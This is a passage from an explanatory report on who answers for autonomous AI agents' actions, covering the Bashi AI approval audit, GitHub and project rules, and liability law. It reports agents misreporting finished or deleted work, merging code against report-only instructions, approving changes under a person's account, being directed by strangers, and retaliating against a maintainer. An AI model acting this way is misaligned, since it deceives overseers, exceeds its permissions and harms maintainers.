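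The researchers connect this to a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. They place their agents at level 2, where an agent can complete a defined sub-task such as sending an email. At level 3, an agent also recognises when a task is beyond it and hands over to a person. Level 2 agents with free use of a computer can do damage but cannot yet recognise when they should stop.

#### What an owner could have known

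Owners could see the shared Discord server, so in principle they could have read what non-owners wrote there. Email was harder to monitor, because the agents answered routine messages themselves and passed on the ones that looked odd or suspicious. An agent that has been deceived by a message won't find it suspicious, so the owner is least likely to hear about the messages that matter most.

Asking the agent afterwards might not have helped either. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Some reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. An owner who checked only the agent's report could sincerely believe that the task was done.

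Still, an owner who puts an agent on a shared server or gives it a public email address knows that other people will write to it, even if the owner may not know who they will be or what they'll ask for. "I didn't know that this person was directing it" is therefore a weaker excuse than a Cline user's "I didn't know that I had it", and weaker still if the owner gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine.

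#### Whose fault it was

Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and do not claim that an AI agent is a moral agent or a legal person. They describe accountability, delegated authority and responsibility for later harm as unresolved questions that need urgent attention from lawyers, policymakers and researchers. They also call for protocols to settle who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm.

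That caution is reasonable for a paper about security failures, but the roles it defines let us say a bit more. The researchers who misused other people's agents in the study were invited to do so. Outside a laboratory, a non-owner who deliberately misuses someone else's agent deserves most of the blame, because they know what they are doing. That person may also be the hardest to find, because the harmful email or command comes from the agent and is traced first to its owner.

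Among the others, the owner was usually best placed to limit the damage. They could have restricted the agent's tools, kept private files off its machine, or allowed only certain accounts to give it instructions. But this takes some skill, and ordinary users will mostly accept the software's default settings. The software's developers could reduce the danger for everyone by making it check who is giving an order before doing anything destructive. The model's provider can train the model to be warier of strangers, but can't know who owns a particular agent unless the software supplies that information.

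Sometimes the director may be another agent. The study also found unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another, and something similar happened in AI Village's dispute over the unpaid loan. In such a case, an owner could read every message from humans and still miss the one that influenced the agent.

### How someone could show that they didn't know

A person whose agent has done something embarrassing can easily claim ignorance. They could say that a tampered download installed the agent, that it exceeded its permissions, or that a stranger was directing it. Some of these claims would be easier to check than others.

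A developer who blamed the Cline release would need to have installed version 2.3.0 during those eight hours on 17 February. A copy that nobody set up would have no name, no chosen personality and no access to a model. If the agent had a goal and a carefully written soul document, someone must have configured it, though not necessarily the developer. But the evidence would be on the developer's computer, where the developer could change it.

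Outsiders can check what happened in the Northeastern study because the researchers published the full Discord conversations. A private owner may also have a chat history, which would identify the accounts that wrote to the agent, though not necessarily the people behind them. The agent's notes are less useful because the agent and its owner can edit them.

Muse probably has the best records of the three. According to Techlicious, Meta says it keeps a full audit trail of what the agent does. That trail should contain the permission Robb gave, the messages Muse sent, and when it first asked him about the sale. Robb can publish his screenshots, but Meta, which is a party to the dispute, holds the complete record.

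## Agent approvals recorded under a person's name at Bashi AI

Unlike Robb, Adam Manji had the transcripts of his own agents' work, but he still couldn't say which changes he had approved. He is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how AI agents submitted approvals through his GitHub account. Sometimes an agent passed on his decision, and sometimes he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub shows them all as ordinary approvals by him.

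Nobody was hiding here. Manji's name was on the account, and he investigated himself and published the results.

### Why auditors look for a second person

Bashi AI's prospective clients wanted to know how it would protect their confidential financial documents. The company therefore began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for these audits. One of them, CC8.1 in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), is that a company authorises, tests and approves changes to software before putting them into use.

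The reason for having a second person is separation of duties. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, defines this as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system on their own. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck shouldn't also be able to prepare it. Under the two-person rule, any authorised user may take the first step, but a different user must take the second. In software, this means a programmer's back door or mistake can get through only if someone else approves the change.

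SOC 2 doesn't require this for every change. *Trust Services Criteria* includes guidance that managers should separate incompatible duties, but allows other controls where this is impractical, as it might well be in a team of three. Bashi AI chose a second approval as its evidence. Its rule allowed a change into the main branch (the shared copy of the code that everyone builds on) only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the automatic tests had passed.

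The two-person rule is meant to involve two people, but GitHub can only count accounts. This normally makes no difference, because each account stands for one person. It mattered a great deal at Bashi AI, where agents' approvals were recorded under a person's name.

### How the team worked and what Manji studied

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel and gave them different roles. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's agents used his, and the engineers' agents used theirs.

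The study covers all 786 pull requests the company merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 came from his account without a marker, and he included them because agents opened nearly all of his pull requests. He confirmed this from transcripts for 330 of the 342 that he could check.

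To find out who had approved and merged the changes, Manji searched the transcripts for the agents' commands and matched each one to the event that GitHub recorded soon afterwards. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one error, in which an agent had done the merge but with a later command. The method therefore seems reliable for showing that an agent acted, though it can't show who wanted the action.

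Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September. They cover what Manji calls the gated phase, which began on 28 September, when the team started working under the approval rule. The rule was fully in force from 3 October.

The study covers one repository at one startup, and its main result comes from two weeks of work, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. This is less of a concern because the results don't flatter him. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, which he is keeping private to protect clients, but he plans to release his analysis scripts.

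### 71 approvals with no known decision-maker

Some merges during the twelve weeks lacked the evidence the rule required. From 3 October, though, all 263 changes merged into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had a valid approval from a second account and a passing test. An auditor who looked only at GitHub would have seen the control work every time.

An agent submitted the only valid approval for 71 of the 263 changes (27%) through Manji's account. Of these 71 changes, 57 also carried markers from an agent on the engineer's side. GitHub showed those 57 as a colleague's work approved by the technical lead, although one agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the live product.

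Manji's account approved 86 of his colleagues' pull requests in the gated phase, and agents submitted every approval. They used a direct command for some and a script for others, which approved a change only if its automatic checks had passed.

Nobody can establish who decided the 71 approvals. Manji doesn't claim that all of them lacked a human decision. Agents may have decided nearly all of them or only a few, and the only evidence that Manji decided any is his own word.

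The other 192 merges had approvals from the engineers' accounts, and 185 of those changes had come from Manji's agents. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't check whether agents had submitted those approvals too.

### One change from opening to merge

Manji gives an ordinary example from the period when the rule was fully in force. An engineer's account opened a pull request that changed 922 lines, and all four of its original commits carried agent markers. It passed the automatic tests. A script run by Manji's agents then updated it to match the main branch, creating a new version. The other engineer's account approved that version, the tests passed on it, and Manji's account merged it about 40 seconds later.

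GitHub recorded the author's account, the approving account, the version approved, the test result and the time of the merge. The table compares this change with one of the 71 that Manji's account approved, for which his agents' transcripts add some detail.

| Step | The 922-line change | One of the 71 | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the code | An engineer's account opened it; agent markers on its commits | An engineer's account opened it; agent markers in 57 of the 71 cases | How much an agent wrote |
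| Reviewing it | The approval itself | An agent's review, in the transcripts | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | No record | No record | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Submitting the approval | The other engineer's account | Manji's account, used by an agent | For the 922-line change, whether a person or an agent submitted it |
| Merging it | Manji's account, through the agents' script | Manji's account, nearly always through an agent or its script | Who gave the instruction |

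The transcripts help with most steps, but no source records who decided to accept either change. Manji points out that separation of duties is about that decision. An approval on GitHub proves only that someone or something with access to an account approved a particular version at a particular time. The account's owner may have decided to accept the change or may never have heard of it.

This also affects research on public projects. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools and found that people kept almost all the authority to merge. They classified an account as an agent if GitHub listed it as a bot or if its login contained a word such as "bot" or "claude". Under that method, everything Manji's agents did through his account would probably count as human. Chung and Hassan warn that the logs show who carried out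 a merge, not who decided on it, but they raise this about merges by automated accounts. The Bashi AI case gives reason for the same doubt about merges that look human.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 AI-generated pull requests had no recorded review. Human accounts took part in reviewing only about 16%. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, the AI-generated ones were slightly more likely to get a review (71% against 65%), so neglect of AI code doesn't fully explain the 61%. If agents were using some of the accounts that looked human, the true share reviewed by humans is lower than 16%.

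### What the engineers read

Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed changes. One gave a 3 out of 5, and the other a 4, to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line. The engineer who answered 3 also used review agents, which read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, read the text that would go out under the engineer's name, and decided whether to post it.

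That is a real human decision, but Manji acknowledges that someone who checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed. Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code. One found a test that had passed in the automatic run but failed three out of five times on their own computer.

Even when a person makes a clear decision, GitHub may not record it accurately. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as plain approvals, and Manji's account merged them without the fix. To an auditor, the engineer would appear to have approved both changes without the fix.

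The two people were answering their own manager, so they may have held back some criticism. Their answers are still the only evidence in the study about what anyone read.

### Why Manji can't say what he approved

Manji delegated both deciding whether to approve a change and recording the approval, two tasks that usually go together. On GitHub, an approval appears in his name whether an agent made the decision or only passed on his. He didn't note at the time which had happened, and the transcripts can't show who decided because they record what an agent reviewed but not whether Manji read the change.

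Volume was part of the problem. The 71 approvals over two weeks come to about five a day. If every change were as long as the 922-line example, reading them all would have meant more than 4,500 lines a day, while also directing many agents. Larger companies handle far more changes. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September. But volume doesn't explain the missing record at Bashi AI, since noting "I decided this one" or "the agent decided" five times a day would have taken a minute or two.

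Manji also can't infer his decisions from his instructions. On 19 August, he found through a routine query, not the agent's report, that an agent he had started for research had merged two pull requests, despite explicit instructions to report and take no action. His team later wrote 45 standing corrections for agents to follow, but 35 were only text that an agent might not receive or obey. An action through Manji's account could therefore be something he had decided, delegated, or forbidden.

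Managers have always signed documents that other people prepared, and the signature binds them whether or not they read the page. One could argue that none of this matters much for the same reason, and that is fair as far as who should answer for the code. Chung and Hassan similarly distinguish endorsing a particular change from being accountable for the code afterwards, and a team can be accountable even when no person clearly approved the change. If one of the 71 changes exposed a client's documents, the client would know whom to complain to.

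The reply works less well for separation of duties, which exists to get an independent second review of a change. All of the company's agents ran on Claude Code, so an agent reviewing another agent's work may well miss the same faults. If the client whose documents were exposed asked Manji why the company had accepted the change, he would be the person accountable for it, but he might have no explanation beyond what the agent wrote.

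### Approvals in the agent's own name

Automatic approval can avoid this confusion. GitHub's Copilot agent can now submit approvals that count towards a project's requirements (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can choose which files Copilot may approve. The approval appears under Copilot's name, so nobody reading it later will think a colleague checked the code.

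Meta goes further with a system called RADAR, which sorts changes by risk and puts some into use without waiting for a person. Nagappan (2026) reports in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The changes RADAR reviewed caused serious faults at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that difference is expected because RADAR is designed to pick out the safer changes. But Meta can at least compare the results, because it knows which changes went through the automatic process. Bashi AI can't make that comparison for its 71 approvals because it doesn't know which ones involved a human decision.

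### What Manji recommends

Manji lists eight measures for teams whose agents work this way. Only one was fully in place during the study.

| Recommendation | Tried at Bashi AI? |
|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity, require approval from a person, and let only people change the approval rules | No |
| Require someone other than the last person to alter the code to approve it | No |
| Put the agent session's identifier in every review and merge message | No |
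| Decide which branches need evidence, and apply the rules to them | No |
| Make merge tools look up the specific required test on the exact version | Yes |
| Regularly recheck every merge for a valid approval and test result | Once, for the study |
| Log every change to the approval rules, with who made it and why | No |
| Periodically ask reviewers what they read and what they rely on | Not as a routine; the survey asked once |

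The first recommendation does the most to address the 71 approvals. Separate accounts for agents wouldn't be enough on their own, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people in GitHub's code-owners file, which specifies whose approval a change needs. Those people would also have to keep agents from using their accounts, because if an agent can write the record of a person's decision, the record isn't independent evidence that the person decided anything.

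This would show that a person clicked the button, but not that they read the code, and reviewers could still develop approval fatigue. Manji also wants teams to state what an approval means. According to one engineer, an approval at Bashi AI means that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they read every line.

Three days after the study ended, agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to adopt the first four measures before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted. No auditor had yet assessed the evidence, so it was unclear whether one would accept those approvals.

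## Rules made by projects and code-hosting platforms

GitHub's standard terms make an account's owner responsible for whatever happens through the account. Manji is therefore responsible for all 71 approvals that his agents submitted, whether or not he decided any of them. This rule would close much of the accountability gap if GitHub always knew who owned an account, but people can open a free account without giving their name.

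Maintainers who receive unwanted code from an agent therefore usually must deal with it without the operator's help. They can protect their own projects fairly well, but few of the available measures have consequences for the operator, and an agent that one project rejects can try another.

### What GitHub requires of automated accounts

GitHub's terms, in the version that took effect on 27 April 2026, don't let software register its own account. They allow a person to set up a "machine account" to perform automated tasks. That person must accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct it, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

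Under this clause, someone who gives an agent a broad goal and comes back a week later is as responsible as someone who approved every pull request. It also covers MJ Rathbun's suggestion that it had deployed itself. Any person who set up the account is responsible for it, and if the agent registered it alone, the account broke the rules from the start.

GitHub can remove content that breaks its rules, and it can suspend or close any account at any time, with or without a reason. It can also cut off an account that makes excessive automated requests. None of these measures compensates a maintainer for lost time. According to a plain-language summary in the terms, GitHub "will not be involved" if users harm each other or get into a dispute.

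Losing an account also hurts some operators much more than others. Kai Gritun's operator would have lost a record of accepted work that the agent was using as a credential. MJ Rathbun's operator was running an anonymous experiment and could have started again with a new email address. GitHub's terms allow each person only one free machine account, but GitHub can't enforce that limit unless it notices that two accounts belong to the same person.

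GitHub doesn't appear to have penalised either operator. An earlier version of its terms applied in February, when both agents were active, and Shambaugh wanted MJ Rathbun's account to stay online for his own reason. Users must also follow GitHub's acceptable-use policies. A 2021 copy bans harassment and "excessive automated bulk activity" such as spamming. If the current wording is similar, the article about Shambaugh might well count as harassment. Kai Gritun is a harder case because it didn't work unusually fast and quite a few maintainers accepted its code.

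### Turning pull requests off or capping them

Since February 2026, maintainers have also had ways to stop unwanted code before anyone has to review it. GitHub introduced the first two settings in the table below two days after MJ Rathbun published its article (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a cap on the number of pull requests an outsider can have open in a project (GitHub, 2026) and let projects close their issues to outsiders (GitHub, 2026). An organisation can set one cap for all its projects (GitHub, 2026, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*). Exemptions followed in October (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

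| Date | What a project can do | What an outside agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn pull requests off | Open issues |
| 13 February | Let only collaborators open pull requests | Comment on pull requests and open issues |
| 17 June | Cap each outsider's open pull requests | Open drafts, or close one request and open another |
| 29 June | Let only collaborators open issues | Open pull requests, if the project accepts them |
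| 28 October | Exempt some outsiders from the cap | Exceed the cap from an old or proven account |

A project's collaborators are the people it trusts to change its code directly. If matplotlib had accepted pull requests only from collaborators, MJ Rathbun could not have opened the one that Shambaugh rejected. But the restriction would also have excluded the beginners for whom matplotlib had reserved the issue.

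A cap on pull requests is a milder measure. The account that opened 12 pull requests at DataFusion in under three hours would have had to stop at three under the cap the project later adopted. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that pull requests from Copilot or another AI agent count towards the user's limit, so an operator can't get around it by running several agents through one account.

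However, the cap limits how many requests can be open at once, not the total. Maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' sample closed half of the rejected requests within about six and a half hours. If each rejection took that long, an agent allowed three open requests could send about 11 a day, and more if maintainers rejected them faster. The agent can also close its own requests to make room. The cap applies to each account separately, so 167 accounts with three requests each could fill DataFusion's queue of 500.

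Caps would have done even less about Kai Gritun, which sent 103 pull requests to 95 repositories. A cap of one per repository would have delayed at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledges that a cap "does nothing when someone opens pull requests across hundreds of repositories at once". It is exploring controls that would work across projects. These would help much more here, because only GitHub can easily see an account's activity across all of them.

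The October exemptions are meant to spare maintainers from listing trusted people by hand. A project can let someone exceed the cap if their account is old enough or if the project has already accepted enough of their code. A project learns little from either test about who is operating the account. The person who sent Neil the typo fixes had an account that would pass any reasonable age test. Kai Gritun's account was days old and would have failed one, but 22 projects had already accepted its code, and it would have been exempt in any of those that required only one accepted request.

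### GitHub's evidence that caps work

GitHub quotes three maintainers to support its claim that caps are "cutting down the noise". Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said the cap kept outside contributions manageable. The third, Vincent Koc, works on OpenClaw, which had received so many pull requests that it built its own bots to fight spam.

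The people quoted are informed, and Tindle's point about morale matters, given how much the flood had discouraged Lamb. But GitHub chose the quotations to promote its own feature, and Tindle said only that he expected the cap to help with the backlog.

GitHub's post gives only one measurement, which is that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the time of the post. People are merging more code, much of it presumably within their own teams, but the figure doesn't measure what happened to projects that adopted a cap. GitHub could find out by comparing those projects with similar ones that didn't, and checking whether reviews became faster and whether newcomers' code still got in. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to believe that caps make maintainers' work more bearable, but we don't know by how much.

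### Rules about humans and agents

Projects also write their own policies. Chiang reports that by 20 November, a website called Open Source Says No had listed 221 large or widely used projects with a policy on AI contributions. Only 24 banned AI-generated contributions. Most of the others accepted AI help on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

A written rule doesn't stop an agent from opening a pull request. Matplotlib already required that a human understand the change, but the agent MJ Rathbun opened a pull request anyway. The rule did let Shambaugh close it without finding fault with the code, which saved him time until the agent retaliated. The agent then carried on with other projects. Its operator lost nothing and may not have known the rule existed.

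The rule also depends on knowing that a contributor is an agent. That was easy with MJ Rathbun, but nothing on Kai Gritun's profile identified it as an agent. A ban is easier to apply to honest contributors than to operators who ignore it. Godot, for example, rejected a fix that de Icaza had openly made with AI.

Lamb reports that DataFusion now uses its AI policy to ask agents directly to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight. An agent preparing a contribution might read the policy even if its operator is indifferent and never will. A well-behaved model could then stop or ask its operator to look at the change. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and an agent that has been told not to bother its operator has conflicting instructions.

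When agents ignore the policy, the maintainers close their requests faster than before. They use a script that labels "prolific authors" who seem to put very little effort into each change. They then close a request if its author leaves review comments unanswered or replies with clearly unedited agent output. This rule would probably have applied to MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent to respond to maintainers by itself.

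Lamb also asks for changes much more readily than he used to. One pull request arrived with more than 1,200 changed lines, and after several rounds of requests the project merged a version with 191. Asking for changes is one of the few measures that require more work from the sender, but somebody at DataFusion has to read the long version first. An agent can also answer each request within minutes without its operator noticing. The measure works best on people who care whether their code is merged.

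### Moving the cost of testing to the sender

DataFusion also moved its tests of outside code to contributors' forks to end the hours-long waits for its shared computers. A fork is a contributor's own copy of the project, and tests run there use the contributor's allowance of computing time on GitHub. Lamb says the tests on DataFusion's own repository take minutes again.

This is the clearest before-and-after result for any of these measures. The measure works regardless of who the operator is or whether they care, because an account that sends 12 changes now mostly delays its own tests. The effect on the operator is still small, since an agent can simply wait, and running tests on someone else's allowance doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to read. After all these changes, Lamb wrote on 1 December that the number of open pull requests was still climbing.

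Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, explained in January that pull requests had not been a problem for the project because nobody needs to review one until it has passed all 200 of the project's automatic test jobs. The tests can therefore reject an agent's broken code before a maintainer spends time on it. This works only for faults that a test can detect, and smaller projects may have few tests.

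### Why curl stopped paying for security reports

A person had to investigate each security report that curl received. From April 2019, the project had paid bug bounties, which are rewards for finding security holes. Chiang reports that it confirmed 87 holes and paid out more than $100,000, which works out to an average of over $1,100 each.

In earlier years, more than 15% of the submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. From 2025, less than 5% did, so the maintainers went from checking fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to checking more than 20. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the AI-generated reports as taking hours each to validate. A sender with a 5% chance of success could expect to earn an average of about $55 per report, and a model can write one for much less.

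Stenberg announced on 26 January that the programme would close at the end of the month, because he wanted to remove the incentive to make up reports. Anyone could still report a fault privately, but would no longer be paid. Slop reports had stopped arriving by April, as one would expect if many senders had wanted the money.

Curl could end the rewards without identifying anybody or deciding whether a human had written a report. Without rewards, even operators who never read curl's rules had less reason to point an agent at the project. Some operators may have turned to projects that still pay. The change also ended rewards for honest researchers, who had found 87 genuine faults.

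Removing rewards does little to deter operators who aren't seeking them. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently wanted to see what would happen, and AI Village wanted its agents to be kind. For ordinary pull requests, the main reward is often credit, which Neil describes as "a kind of currency" that recruiters take into account. Individual projects can withhold credit by rejecting code, but GitHub decides how prominently to display it on people's profiles.

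### Projects that use their own agents

A few projects now refuse all outside code. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). The project turns bug reports and proposed fixes into issues, and feature requests into discussions. Flue's maintainers then decide how to handle them and can have their own agents write the code. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests.

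A project that writes its own prompts knows which model it used and what instructions it gave. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, says his team trusts an agent setup that has repeatedly fixed a certain kind of bug more than it trusts agents run by outsiders.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI software, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in late June. The company then set up a team of agents, some to reproduce bugs and others to write or review fixes, with a human making the final decision to merge. Four weeks later, Vercel said these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much work the agents do, not how many of the closed issues were solved. The users who reported the problems may not consider them solved.

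Flue's refusal to accept outside code stops an agent with a goal such as "improve open-source software" from getting its code in, and stops its operator from gaining credit as a contributor. The agent can still supply text that becomes an issue, which someone or something must sort through, and it can go to another project. If many popular projects follow Flue, the projects that stay open may receive more code from such agents, and these projects often lack the money for agents of their own.

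The change also makes it clearer who answers for the code. When an agent at Vercel breaks something, users know who to complain to, as they did with Todd Rinaldo's Perl modules.

### Hosting platforms with stricter rules

Two smaller alternatives to GitHub have taken a stricter position on AI. Members of Codeberg, a non-profit platform, voted in July to ban projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code, according to It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI*. A month later, SourceHut (2026) announced that it would also change its terms to limit the use of language models.

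The programmer Armin Ronacher objected that the Codeberg rule would be vague and hard to enforce, because he couldn't say what percentage of his recent projects he had written himself. He argued that if the problem was spam and abuse of resources, the platform should write rules against those. His argument holds for unsupervised agents, since an agent whose own code is on GitHub can pester hundreds of strangers, and a project written almost entirely by AI may never bother anyone. Codeberg's members had other reasons for the rule, including AI's effect on free software as a whole, but an operator it excludes can quickly move to GitHub.

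### What the filters do to human newcomers

A new account with no history may belong to an agent or to a student contributing code for the first time, and many maintainers no longer have time to find out which. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave the author's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 requests, and bots did so for 12 more. One bot, at Hugging Face's Transformers library, lists "New GitHub account" among its common reasons for flagging a request. Bots also flagged or closed 54 requests only because they looked AI-generated, and maintainers often did the same.

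Some of these senders were probably beginners. Raskin and colleagues take some comfort from how few authors protested. This is only partly reassuring, because a nervous beginner who gets a rejection labelled "slop" is more likely to leave than to argue. Acceptance of code from one-time contributors fell in 2025, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the flagged requests. GitHub also concedes that restrictions can disproportionately affect well-meaning first-time contributors.

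Maintainers have also become less keen on newcomers in general. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, recalls giving them priority because DataFusion needed programmers and teaching people was an investment in the community. He now plans to concentrate on people who use the software, and argues that beginners can learn faster from AI tools than from overworked volunteers. That may be true of programming skills, but projects will still need maintainers, and a chatbot can't promote anyone to that role.

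These controls affect newcomers very differently. A cap of three hardly affects someone sending their first pull request, but a collaborators-only setting excludes them completely. Matplotlib made its rule partly to help newcomers. The controls are unfair to newcomers mainly when they treat a short history as evidence of bad work.

Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, proposes that projects rely on reasons anyone can check when they reject changes. A build failure, for example, means that the software doesn't compile or pass its automatic checks, whoever wrote the change. Maintainers in the study cited build failures 42 times, duplicates of other requests 76 times, missing evidence of testing 67 times, and work on an issue that belonged to somebody else 15 times. A beginner who gets one of these reasons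 at least learns what to fix.

This is a fairer way to begin, and it needn't take much of a maintainer's time, because software can do most of the checking. But those four reasons account for only 200 of the requests the researchers examined, or at most 11%. Some of the requests that maintainers closed without giving a reason may have had the same faults. Maintainers also rejected 122 changes because they made no sense and others because they had no apparent value, and no automatic test can determine whether a change makes sense or has value.

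Some projects ask strangers for a little more evidence before turning them away. A bot at Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks people whose requests look AI-generated to add a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. A real beginner can do this in a few minutes, even with a new account. A capable agent can take a screenshot too, but the maintainer then has at least some evidence that the change works.

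## Legal liability when the operator says the agent acted alone

GitHub's rule that an account's owner is responsible for an agent's actions is part of a contract between the owner and GitHub, so it doesn't entitle a maintainer to compensation. To get compensation, the maintainer needs a claim that a court will accept, and the operator may respond that they didn't tell the agent to do what it did.

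Saying the agent acted alone is a poor defence in most civil cases, because the court asks whether the operator was careful, not whether they intended the result. It is a much better defence to a criminal charge of hacking, which requires intent, or to a defamation claim by a public figure. Many people whom agents have bothered would lose their cases anyway, because courts seldom make an operator compensate a stranger for wasted time.

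### The airline that blamed its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known rejection of the idea that software is responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

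Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is his summary, so Air Canada may never have made the argument so directly. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

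The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
2. What it told them was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It had been negligent in telling them this.
4. They reasonably relied on it.
5. They lost money as a result.

Moffatt proved all five elements of negligent misrepresentation and won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada was liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, whether or not anyone at the airline knew what the chatbot was telling people.

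The decision carries limited weight elsewhere. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and the airline's defence was weak because it relied on a contract without supplying the relevant part. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. The duty of care also came from the relationship between a company and its customer. A customer misled by a company's agent today is in much the same position as Moffatt, but Scott Shambaugh was not a customer of MJ Rathbun's operator when the agent attacked him.

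### California's ban on the defence

California has banned this defence. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

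The law covers hobbyists as well as companies because it applies to anyone who "used" AI. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". An OpenClaw agent easily meets that definition.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, though. It takes away one answer to a lawsuit, and the person suing must still prove a claim such as negligence. The section also leaves defendants free to present two kinds of evidence, a point that the California Legislature clarified with amendments in September 2025:

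- **Any other defence**, including evidence about causation (whether the defendant's conduct led to the harm) and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person could have expected it).
- **Other people's fault**, so that an operator can try to shift part of the blame to the model's developer, for example.

Operators could revive the banned defence by arguing about foreseeability. An operator might concede that the agent's autonomy is no excuse, then argue that nobody could have foreseen a coding agent writing an attack on a volunteer. The evidence for the two arguments would be almost identical. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. No court appears to have decided how to distinguish the banned argument from the permitted one.

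The argument that the harm was unforeseeable also gets weaker with each well-known incident. It was reasonable in January 2026, but it would be much harder to make for an operator who started a combative blogging agent after the technology press had widely covered the matplotlib story.

### What the FTC chair said, and what force it has

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also rejects the defence. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he objected to the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes him comparing an agent to a hammer, whose user "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct". Ferguson also said that in many cases where AI companies had reported agents escaping their control, the audit trails would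 show that someone had instructed the agents.

Comparing an agent to a hammer works when the operator gives a direct order. It works less well when the operator sets a broad goal, because a hammer doesn't choose what to hit. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, they asked for bug fixes and a blog, and the agent attacked a stranger without being told to. The operator may still deserve the consequences, but for being careless with a tool that chooses its own targets.

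Ferguson's remarks have no legal force of their own. The binding text is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that two years earlier Ferguson insisted that an unfairness case needs proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid. The FTC's proposed policy statement on AI, open for comment until July 2026, addresses state laws that require companies to alter their models' output, not what agents do.

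Even a formal government statement about agents wouldn't create new duties. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, quotes a commitment that the government will not use such documents to force outsiders to do more than a statute or regulation already requires.

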